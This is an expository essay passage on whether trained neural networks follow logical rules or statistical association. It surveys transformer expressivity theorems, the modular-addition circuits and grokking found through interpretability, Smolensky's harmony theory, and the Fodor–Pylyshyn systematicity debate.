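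A circuit like this has a fixed number of input lines, but a transformer applies the same weights to texts of different lengths, so a logical description of it needs variables that stand for positions in the text. The transformer stores a list of numbers for each token. Each layer has two steps. For each position, the attention step scores all the positions visible from it and brings in an average of their numbers, weighted by the scores. A small network then processes each position separately.

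Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, turned these operations into a programming language called RASP. Its "select" and "aggregate" commands correspond to attention, and its other operators correspond to the small network. A compiler can turn a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A program also shows how many layers its task should need, and Weiss and colleagues found that this helped predict how many their trained transformers needed. Compiled transformers still differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they often have more layers than they need and store far more numbers per token than usual.

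Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved an exact match between a type of transformer and a logic. Their theorem concerns transformers that accept or reject strings:

Masked hard-attention transformers with strict masking and no position embeddings recognize exactly the sets of non-empty strings that formulas of linear temporal logic can define.

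Hard attention means that each position takes in numbers from only the highest-scoring position, with ties going to the leftmost or the rightmost. Masking limits a position to those before it or those after it, and strict masking also excludes the position itself. "No position embeddings" means that nothing in the input marks where a token stands. The theorem allows exact real numbers, but Yang and colleagues show that such a transformer can produce only finitely many values, so unlimited precision gives it no advantage.

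Linear temporal logic has statements about one position at a time, such as "this token is b", and joins them with "and", "or", "not", "since" and "until". "A since B" is true at a position if B was true at some earlier position and A was true at every position in between. The formula "this token is #, and (b since #)", read at the last position, is true of any string that ends with a #, any number of b's, and another #. The logic can express the order of symbols but not periodic counting. For example, it can define the set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on, but not the set of strings made of an even number of a's.

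For example, Yang and colleagues describe a program that checks whether brackets balance when they nest at most two deep. It first marks every opening bracket that is immediately followed by a closing bracket, and marks that closing bracket too. In (())(()()), this leaves ()() unmarked. Ignoring the marked brackets, the program then uses attention to check that each opening bracket is immediately followed by a closing one and each closing bracket is immediately preceded by an opening one. This string passes, but ((())) fails because it leaves two unmarked opening brackets in a row. The same steps work for strings of any length, which no lookup table could handle.

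The theorem doesn't apply to real transformers, which use soft attention that averages over many positions. Yang and colleagues treat hard attention as a step toward understanding soft attention, though they note that trained transformers often focus on very few positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, dealt with soft attention. Here precision matters. An even average over n tokens gives each one a weight of 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits that weight rounds to zero once the text is long enough. They therefore let the number of bits grow with the length of the text, at most in proportion to its logarithm. For every such transformer that gives yes-or-no answers, they proved, some sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers gives the same answer on every string. This logic has the usual "some position" and "every position",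 plus M, which means "at least half of the positions". The following sentence is true of strings in which some number of a's comes first and the same number of b's follows:

M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k, l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

At least half of the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The theorem shows that every transformer it covers has a matching sentence in this logic. It doesn't show the converse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no matching transformer.

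Later work has found exact matches for other types of transformer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) adds blank tokens after the input and uses attention that averages over the positions that tie for the highest score. With a fixed number of layers, and a number of blank tokens that can grow as any fixed power of the input length, these transformers recognise exactly what first-order logic can define when its majority quantifiers range over pairs of positions. The construction implements rules over variables quite literally, using the blank tokens as memory for the variables. A formula with three variables has 1,000 possible assignments on a 10-token string, and each assignment gets its own blank token.

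*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that such transformers match a weaker temporal logic, whose only temporal operator expresses that something was true at an earlier position. Transformers are much more powerful when they can write out intermediate steps before answering, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that they can then in principle run any algorithm.

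### Why expressive power is not enough

None of these theorems is about training. The one about majority quantifiers holds for every setting of the weights, including random weights and weights that only memorise the training data, so the existence of a matching formula isn't in itself evidence for logic over statistics. The formula may also be too long for anyone to read. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), one step in translating a fixed-precision transformer into a program increases the program's size by at most the order of p²d² × 2^(p²d), where p is the number of bits and d is how many numbers the transformer stores per token. With 16 bits and 128 numbers, the exponent is 32,768.

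Training may miss a short, readable program even when one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a short RASP program for a task doesn't make the task easy to learn. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learned. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, since many of the "easy" predictions rely on hand-made constructions. For instance, parity is easy for threshold circuits, but the transformers couldn't fit even their training examples.

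Some of the theories were too pessimistic. Those that assume hard attention predict that transformers cannot compute majority votes, but small transformers learned to, even on longer strings than they had trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports that transformers tend to handle new input lengths on tasks that a short RASP program can solve, but not on others. These results are clues about what training favours, but to show that it has built a particular procedure, researchers have to look inside a trained network.

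### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it "grokking". The high test accuracy rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't show how the network adds.

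Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines those of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

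It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. Going past the top of the circle subtracts 113 without a separate step.

For example, 60 + 80 is 140, or 27 modulo 113. At frequency 1, each unit adds about 3.19 degrees to a number's angle. The angles for 60 and 80 are 191.2 and 254.9 degrees, which add up to 446.0, or 86.0 after a full turn. That is the angle for 27, which scores 1. But 28 is only 3.19 degrees away and scores 0.998, so a small error in the network could change the answer. Any other single frequency has the same problem with a different number. At frequency 14, 28 scores only 0.712, but 35 scores 0.998.

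The network solves this by adding the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for 60 + 80 if all five counted equally, though in the real network they count only roughly equally.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
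| 27 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 28 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 35 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 43 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 43, which ties with 11. The margin has grown from 0.002 to 2.4.

The researchers first found signs of this algorithm in the network's weights and activities. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. These fits could be a coincidence or a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also intervened by changing the network's internal activity to see whether its output changed as their hypothesis predicted.

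Replacing the activity of those 433 units with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The algorithm also implies that only ten directions in the hidden layer matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. With those directions removed, the loss jumped to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The 70% improvement is especially strong evidence for the formula, because if it were only a rough summary of some messier computation, removing the rest should have made the network worse.

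### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies left in its output, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the five frequencies did little harm. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs the test loss stayed flat, but the network increasingly relied on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. The adding circuit was therefore forming well before it visibly affected test accuracy. The test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as the memorised answers faded.

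The cause appears to be weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The adding circuit gets the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once the training loss is close to zero. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised on this task. With enough training data, they generalised without delay.

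*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes how Varma and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in 2023. A network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, but a circuit that adds doesn't need larger weights as the number of pairs grows. The theory predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough dataset, and experiments confirmed this. Grokking was soon found in deep networks other than transformers, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), though some researchers had suspected that it was unique to transformers.

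As with XOR, a statistical procedure produced the circuit, and weight decay is close to a standard penalty in regression. But modular addition is better evidence for the logical view, because about 8,900 pairs were new to the network. Each individual number still appeared in roughly 68 training pairs, and the network has no way to represent a 114th number. It applies one rule to every pair from a fixed set of numbers, which is a much narrower ability than applying a rule to anything that might fill a variable.

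### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them used the algorithm above, called the Clock. The Clock has to multiply one input's cosine by the other's, which attention can do because it multiplies scores by stored numbers. When the researchers held the attention scores constant across inputs, the network learned a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

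The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 (16 is 4 o'clock). So does every other pair whose midpoint lies on the line through 2 and 8, except pairs whose midpoint is the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which the hidden units in these networks can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

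The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't identify the answer. In the scoring formula, an extra factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| shrinks the scores as two numbers approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted the network with fixed attention to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy was only 33% with one circle but 91% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

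Zhong and colleagues varied how strongly attention could depend on the input and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. But most of their networks used neither in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others that were just as accurate arranged them along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

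This limits what one can conclude from Nanda's result. As with XOR, networks that give the same answers may use different methods. We know that training gave some of these networks a procedure we can write down, but for the rest this is only a reasonable guess.

### Exact answers without classical symbols

Someone who accepts all of this may still deny that the network does anything like logic. A person adding 60 and 80 on paper follows rules about the shapes and positions of digits, and carries where necessary. This is the classical symbol manipulation that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind when they criticised connectionism. The modular addition network instead turns numbers into angles, with no digits or carrying, and the right answer scores highest because five waves peak together there.

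This description of the network is correct, and it rules out one version of the logical view, because a network that computes with cosines is not a classical symbol system running on unusual hardware. Transformers can run such systems, though. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a language, modelled on the if-then rules of cognitive science, whose programs compile into a transformer, but a programmer writes those rules rather than training producing them.

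The objection is weaker against the claim that the method generalises. The trigonometric identities hold for all angles, so the method also works for pairs the network has never seen. That makes it logic-like computation in the sense defined earlier, which doesn't require the intermediate steps to resemble written arithmetic. The cosines are approximate in a real network, but the final step picks the highest score, so the answer is exactly right as long as the errors are too small to change which score is highest.

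### A theory of how gradients could produce discrete structure

*Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, June 2025) is a theoretical paper that tried to explain why many small corrections can produce an orderly solution. It considers a network with one layer of hidden units that square their sums, trained on a general form of modular addition, and describes the network's weights as mixtures of waves. The loss then depends on the weights only through certain averages, over the hidden units, of products of three weights. The loss is zero if the averages that combine the same frequency from both inputs and the output equal 1 and all the others equal 0. A perfect solution can therefore be described by a list of ones and zeros, even though every weight can vary continuously.

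To study training, Wang and Wang replace the hidden units with a continuous distribution, as if the layer were infinitely wide, and the separate steps of gradient descent with a smooth flow. Their main theorem is that each average then moves downhill independently of the others. An average whose target is 1 approaches it as 1 − e^(−Ct), where t is the training time and C is a positive constant.

The theorem assumes that the weights start out with a Gaussian distribution and that each product contains an odd number of weights, at least three. It also assumes that the flow is symmetric, so that rotating or reflecting a unit's weights rotates or reflects their updates in the same way. Wang and Wang acknowledge that this symmetry does not hold by default but suggest that a suitable architecture could enforce it. They also assume real-valued weights, although the wave description uses complex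 numbers, and call the theory an "idealized foundation".

The assumptions also appear to conflict with one another. Under the symmetry, if every weight changes sign, the updates should change sign too. But the slope of a product uvw with respect to u is vw, which stays the same when v and w both change sign. The same is true of any product with an odd number of weights. An update made up of such slopes can satisfy the symmetry only if it is zero, so the weights never move. Unless there is a way around this, the theorem can't explain how a network learns modular addition. The result about ones and zeros still holds because it doesn't depend on the symmetry, but it describes solutions that exist, not how training reaches them.

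## The case that both descriptions hold, at different levels

The modular addition network computes with cosines that vary continuously, yet its answers follow an exact rule. Both descriptions are true, because one concerns the numbers inside the network and the other how its answers relate to its inputs. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that neural networks and rules are generally related in this way, and compared the relation to that between quantum and classical mechanics. In his view, the equations for units and weights are exact, while rules are an approximation that works well under some conditions and badly under others.

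Smolensky was writing about human thought, and he admitted that it was far from clear whether networks were powerful enough for it. But his account is also useful for trained networks, because it gives conditions under which a rule correctly describes a system that has no rules written into it.

### Weights as soft constraints

A positive weight from unit a to unit b works like a constraint that if a is on, b should be on too. A negative weight means that if a is on, b should be off, and the size of the weight is the strength of the constraint. Smolensky calls these constraints soft because other constraints can override them. With a hard rule such as "if p then q", we can conclude q from p whatever other rules there are. But we can't conclude that b is on just because a is on and the weight between them is positive, since b also receives input from other units.

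Suppose a "flies" unit turns on when its sum is above zero, and it has a weight of +2 from "bird" and −3 from "penguin". If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the sum is 2 and the unit turns on. If we add that Tweety is a penguin, the sum falls to −1 and the unit turns off. With soft constraints like these, a new premise often cancels a conclusion that followed from the old ones, which never happens in classical logic.

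Smolensky thought the same thing happens in children, who may say "went" correctly for a while and then switch to "goed". On his account, the connections that produce "went" work well while the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular. As the child learns more regular verbs, strong new connections favour "-ed", and the old ones need further training to compete with them.

If knowledge consists of soft constraints, good reasoning needs a standard other than logical proof. Jerry Fodor had explained reliable reasoning with proof theory. A machine that stores "if p then q" and "p" as formulas can produce "q" by operating on their form, and proof theory guarantees that such operations never lead from truth to falsehood. Smolensky used statistical inference as the standard instead. A network receives part of a situation and fills in the rest, and for suitable networks one can prove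 that it fills in the statistically best answer.

This guarantee is weaker, because the statistically best answer can still be false. But Smolensky's account also covers how the machine acquired the knowledge "if p then q", which Fodor's left to a separate theory. In a network, the learning procedure puts that knowledge into the weights.

He summed this up in the Best Fit Principle. Given an input, a network outputs the set of inferences that, as a whole, best fits the input according to the statistics stored in its connections. Because the inferences have to fit as a whole, the right weight between two units usually depends on all the other weights, not only on how strongly the two units are correlated. The covariance that set the first weight change in the XOR network was therefore only a starting point.

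Smolensky made the principle exact in what he called harmony theory. A number H, the harmony, measures how well a complete state of the network fits the input and the constraints, and the best answer is the state with the highest harmony. Each unit tends to take the value that raises harmony but sometimes takes the other one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the units are. Once the network has settled at a fixed temperature, the probability of finding it in a particular state is proportional to:

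e^(H/T)

If two states differ in harmony by 1, the one with higher harmony is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore turns a mild preference into almost a requirement, even though the constraints haven't changed.

### A network that obeys Ohm's law

Smolensky's main example, which he developed with Mary Riley, is a small network that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Some of its units record whether each current, voltage and resistance has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The question fixes the values of some of these units, and the network computes the rest. Other units, called knowledge atoms, each stand for a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow in one part of the circuit.

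Ohm's law, for example, says that voltage equals current times resistance. If each of the three can rise, fall or stay the same, there are 27 combinations, of which the law allows 13. When current and resistance both rise, voltage must rise, but when one rises and the other falls, voltage can rise, fall or stay the same. The network encodes Ohm's law across many atoms, so no single unit or weight contains it.

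If a battery is connected to two resistors in series and we increase the first resistance, a person might reason about the effects in three steps. The total resistance has risen and the battery hasn't changed, so the current falls. The current through the second resistor has fallen and its resistance hasn't changed, so its voltage falls. The two voltages must still add up to the battery's, so the first resistor's voltage rises.

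Smolensky's network contains no such list of steps. Its units change their values hundreds of times while it works on a question, and he calls each change a microdecision. But the parts of the network settle on their portions of the answer one after another, and he calls each of these events a macrodecision. The macrodecisions happen in essentially the same order as the steps of a conventional program that starts from the facts in the question and applies rules one at a time.

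How closely the answers match the laws depends on the question and on the time available:

| Question | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has exactly one answer | Unlimited | Always the correct answer |
| Has exactly one answer | Limited | More likely to be wrong the less time there is |
| Gives too little information | Unlimited | One of the answers that satisfy all the laws |
| Contradicts itself | Unlimited | An answer that satisfies as many laws as possible |

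When exactly one of the states that fit the question satisfies all the laws, that state has the highest harmony, and Smolensky's theorems guarantee that the network will reach it. The other cases show that the network doesn't have Ohm's law written down inside it, though someone who saw only cases of the first kind might think it did. For example, if the question specifies that the current through a resistor fell while its resistance stayed the same and its voltage rose, every possible answer breaks Ohm's law, so the network's answer does too. Smolensky says that a conventional inference system might deduce anything at all from such a contradiction, and deduce nothing when it has too little information.

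He describes the difference using linguists' distinction between competence and performance. The laws are a theory of the network's competence, meaning which answer goes with which question, and the description of its search through states is a theory of its performance. He says the competence theory is accurate under ideal conditions, but that outside them "it's really been a quantum system all along".

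### What carries over to trained networks

The circuit network's designers built in its knowledge instead of training it, so it shows that a network of soft constraints can obey hard laws, but not that backpropagation would produce such a network. The proof applies to networks whose units keep influencing one another in both directions until they settle into a state of high harmony. It doesn't apply to feedforward networks, which run once from input to output and have no harmony function to maximise.

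Another of Smolensky's examples is somewhat closer to learning. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as "has a ceiling" and "contains a toilet", and computed a network's weights from the answers, though not by backpropagation. When they gave the network a ceiling and an oven as input, it inferred a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. The network had no units for kinds of rooms, but its states of highest harmony matched a typical bathroom, a typical office and so on. The higher-level description is much less exact here than in the circuit network, and Smolensky accepted that one might call it merely metaphorical.

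So his theory doesn't imply that rules accurately describe every network. He expected them to be accurate when a person consciously applies rules and rough when a person relies on intuition. In the conscious case, he suggested, the network stores a rule as a pattern of activity, much as it might store a remembered sentence. When the rule's condition is met, the network retrieves the whole pattern and carries out the action, one rule at a time. Practice then builds direct connections from input to output, which eventually produce the answer before the network can retrieve the rule. On this view, a rule can be either an instruction stored in the network or a summary of what the connections do.

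A rule can still be exactly right about a network's answers within certain limits, even though everything inside the network is a matter of degree. Training produced an example in the modular addition network, though the evidence comes from tests and interventions on that one network rather than from a general theorem. For any other trained network, we have to find out whether a rule describes it and where that description stops being accurate.

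### Association or mere implementation

An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and used it to argue against connectionism. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know one of these sentences and not the other. The natural explanation for why real speakers don't have such gaps is that both sentences are built from the same parts using the same grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that the same must be true of the thoughts the sentences express.

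In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, each thought corresponds to a node that has no parts. A network with a node for one thought needn't have a node for a related one. It might also infer "P" from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", since the nodes for these premises have no structure in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that someone could design a network without such gaps. But they wanted to know why minds never have these gaps, and a theory can explain that only if it includes a mechanism that prevents them.

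If a network only associates items that have no parts, it can't explain why thought is systematic. If it has structured representations, and processes that depend on that structure, it is a symbolic system that happens to run on a network. In that case, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, the network is as irrelevant to psychology as biochemistry is. They pointed out that one can also describe an ordinary computer as a network in which activity spreads between elements with thresholds, but we learn very little about its program from that description.

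They also considered a more modest role for networks, as "analog machines" that carry out the mind's statistical inferences. This is close to the statistical view. They had no objection to it in principle, but they doubted that much of thought consists of statistical inference.

Smolensky answered the first half of the dilemma by saying that the argument works only against networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. In the networks he was concerned with, a thought is a pattern of activity over many units, and a pattern can have parts. In an example he borrowed from Pylyshyn, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, with features such as "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "brown liquid touching porcelain".

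If we start with a can of coffee instead, the remainder is different, since there is no porcelain. So the network has a part that stands for coffee, but that part is only roughly defined and changes with context. Smolensky thought the different coffee patterns were similar enough to have similar effects, and could do nearly the same job as a symbol that is identical every time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had seen Smolensky's article before publication, answered with a simple inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. If it stands for relations that are only similar, we need to know what kind of similarity guarantees the conclusion, and Smolensky hadn't specified one.

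They were right that he owed them an answer, but a network can get such inferences right without identical patterns. A pattern can change with context as long as the change is too small to affect the output, like the small errors in the modular addition network's cosines. Researchers can measure whether the changes are small enough in a given network. The demand for a mechanism is harder to meet. Transformers partly meet it because they apply the same weights at every position, so a network doesn't have to learn separately what "John" means at the start and at the end of a sentence. But this doesn't force a transformer to combine words systematically.

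### Why the hardware matters

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) agreed that networks are a theory of how the brain implements cognition but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. They argued that networks would be irrelevant only if one could fully explain the symbolic level without mentioning what it runs on.

Chater and Oaksford's clearest argument is about speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process that lasts less than a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row. One correct way to add two numbers is to subtract 1 from the second, add 1 to the first, and repeat until the second is 0. But adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way takes a million steps, and most people can do that sum in under a second. The speed of neurons therefore rules out this method as a theory of how people add. Chater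 and Oaksford allowed that the true limit might be ten or a hundred times higher, but even that limit would rule out many methods.

They also showed how a network can follow two rules at once. Suppose it has learned to answer X to the input 1111100010 and Y to the input 1110000001. The new input 1111000011 differs from each in two of its ten digits, so it lies halfway between them. The network's answer will be a blend of X and Y, because every part of its output depends on every part of its input. A conventional program would normally apply one rule or the other, or neither.

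Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a system of rules can be just as flexible if continuously varying quantities in the underlying machinery decide which rule applies. Chater and Oaksford replied that this gives up the claim in dispute. If the choice of rule depends on quantities in the machinery, nobody can predict the system's behaviour from the rules alone.

Chater and Oaksford's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn argues that the network level matters, without denying that there is a symbolic level above it. The same division makes sense for a trained network. We may be able to predict its answer from a rule, but we would have to look at the weights to explain why one input takes more training than another, or what happens when some units are damaged. They also mention learning, which Fodor and Pylyshyn left out of their list of connectionism's attractions. A network can develop its own internal structure,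 whereas on Fodor's theory a learner can only test hypotheses built from concepts it already has.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) return to this debate in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, using modern networks as evidence. They use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns what representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns how those steps happen physically.

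In modular addition, the computational level is the sum of two numbers modulo 113. At the algorithmic level, the Clock and the Pizza are different ways to solve the same kind of problem. The implementation level is the chip on which the network runs. Griffiths and colleagues stress that a formalism doesn't belong to any one level. Logic can define what counts as a correct conclusion, or it can be a hypothesis about the steps by which someone reaches it. When people reason correctly, that is evidence that logic describes the conclusions they reach, but not that they apply rules of logic in their heads.

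Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic systems describe the problem, while neural networks describe the process that approximates its solution. Their main reason is that networks now show the behaviour that used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data. People are also less systematic than the classical theory suggests. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world distort their judgements of whether an argument is valid.

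They also report evidence about the missing mechanism. Training a network on perfectly systematic data doesn't by itself make it generalise systematically, and new architectures alone haven't changed that. Meta-learning has had better results. In this method, a network is trained on many small tasks, each with its own examples to learn from and new cases to answer. If every task groups pictures by shape, the network should learn to group pictures by shape in new tasks too. In the same way, training on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts can make a network more systematic. This explains systematicity by how the network was trained, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn looked for an explanation in its design.

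This proposal sounds like Smolensky's, and his competence theory, which assigns an answer to every question, is close to Marr's computational level. But Smolensky also claimed that macrodecisions happen inside the network, in roughly the order in which a program would apply the rules. A computational-level description implies nothing about intermediate steps, so it could be accurate even if nothing inside the network corresponded to a step of a symbolic procedure.

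The two accounts also differ over which is the approximation, the rules or the network. Smolensky treats the rules as an approximate description of the network, so when the two disagree, the description is wrong. Griffiths and colleagues treat the network as an approximation of a symbolic system, so they count any disagreement as the network's error. These views are compatible, but Smolensky asks how well a set of rules predicts what a network does, while Griffiths and colleagues ask how well a network solves a problem that the rules define.

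A symbolic description is therefore easier to defend at the computational level, but it is also a weaker claim. A network that has memorised its training pairs and one that has learned to add are given the same problem, so we could describe both as approximations to addition, although the first is a very bad one.

Griffiths and colleagues say that modern networks might implement symbolic systems, might be quite unlike them or, most probably, might be somewhere in between. They don't claim to have shown that these networks work without symbols, but their argument weakens the old inference that systematic behaviour implies symbolic machinery. They recommend looking inside a network to find out which machinery it has.

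### Learning one unit at a time

If the macroscopic description can be about rules, perhaps there is also a simple microscopic description of how the network learns them. A hidden unit's error signal depends on the units between it and the output, but ISPGroup's *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training* summarises research which found that, for a given training example, the slope of the loss with respect to a hidden unit's activity stayed either positive or negative throughout training. Training therefore pushes each unit up on some examples and down on others, as if the unit were learning to sort them into two categories.

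For a network with one hidden layer, we can see why. Suppose there is one sigmoid output unit and the labels are 0 and 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope with respect to a hidden unit's activity is:

−(t − y) × y(1 − y) × w

Here w is the weight from the hidden unit to the output. The output y lies strictly between 0 and 1, so t − y is positive for every example labelled 1 and negative for every example labelled 0. The sign of the slope therefore depends only on the label and the sign of w. As long as w keeps its sign, the hidden unit has a fixed target for each example. In a deeper network, the slope is a sum over many paths to the output and could change sign during training, so the regularity ISPGroup describes is a real finding there.

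XOR shows how much such a description leaves out. In the network with an OR unit and a NAND unit, both output weights are positive. The formula therefore gives both hidden units the same target, which is to be on for 01 and 10 and off for 00 and 11. This target is XOR itself, which no single unit can compute. The OR unit meets it on every input except 11, and the NAND unit on every input except 00, so the network works because the two units fail on different inputs.

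Since the targets are the same, the units can only coordinate through the sizes of their error signals. Suppose one unit already works as an OR and the other does nothing useful yet. The output unit then receives the same signal for 11, 01 and 10, so its best output for all three is about 2/3. Its error is −2/3 on 11 and only +1/3 on each of the other two. Training therefore pushes the second unit hardest on 11, the input that the first unit gets wrong. We can describe what each unit learns separately, but to explain why it learns that, we need the error of the whole network.

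The same researchers also measured what they call layer rotation, the angle between a layer's weights at the start of training and later on, expressed as a cosine distance. They report that it has a very consistent relationship with how well the network generalises. This measure reduces all the weights in a layer to one number, so it doesn't show what any particular unit is doing.

### Sound waves and collective memory

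Physicists are used to properties of this kind. All materials conduct sound, whatever the forces between their atoms. Those forces affect the speed of sound, but someone who studied three or four atoms would learn little about why sound waves exist. According to Physics Today, John Hopfield made this comparison in 1982, when neuroscientists were studying how a few neurons affect one another. He wanted to know what many neurons could do together that didn't depend on the details.

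A Hopfield network is a form of memory. Every unit connects to every other, and the network stores all its memories in the same set of weights. If it starts from a state that resembles one of these memories, it usually settles into that memory.

A network of five units can store a memory without depending on any single connection. Each unit is +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is +1 if they have the same value in the memory and −1 if they have different values. If the network starts from the memory with one unit flipped, the other four units all push that unit back towards its correct value. If we remove one of the four connections to the flipped unit, the other three are still enough to recover the memory. Someone who examined the connections one by one would therefore have trouble finding the memory in any of them.

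Hopfield's simplified units were very different from real neurons. Physics Today describes this as a strength of the model because it suggests that associative memory doesn't depend on the details of the neurons. A similar argument would support the idea that a trained network can follow a rule even though no unit or weight contains it.

The comparison with sound is limited, though, because every material conducts sound but not every network computes a rule. Two networks of the same design may differ in whether they do, because of their weights. Which details matter also depends on the level of description. The rule for addition holds for networks that use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, but a description of the Clock is true only of the networks that use it.

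In Physics Today, the physicist William Bialek asks anyone who calls a property of networks emergent to name its "order parameter". An order parameter measures how far a collective state has formed, as magnetisation does for a magnet. Most claims about rules in large networks come without one. For a network trained on modular addition, a fair candidate is how well it performs with all but its five main frequencies removed, which improved long before test accuracy jumped.

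### Against the choice itself

Some writers reject the choice between logic and networks. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy* (1991), Marvin Minsky argued that researchers should stop looking for the one right way to build an intelligent machine. He thought purely numerical networks were bad at reasoning and purely symbolic systems were bad at making the loose, approximate connections that suggest new ideas. He wanted to combine both kinds of component in a larger system, whereas Smolensky proposed that a single network has two descriptions. On both views, the success of one description doesn't rule out the other.

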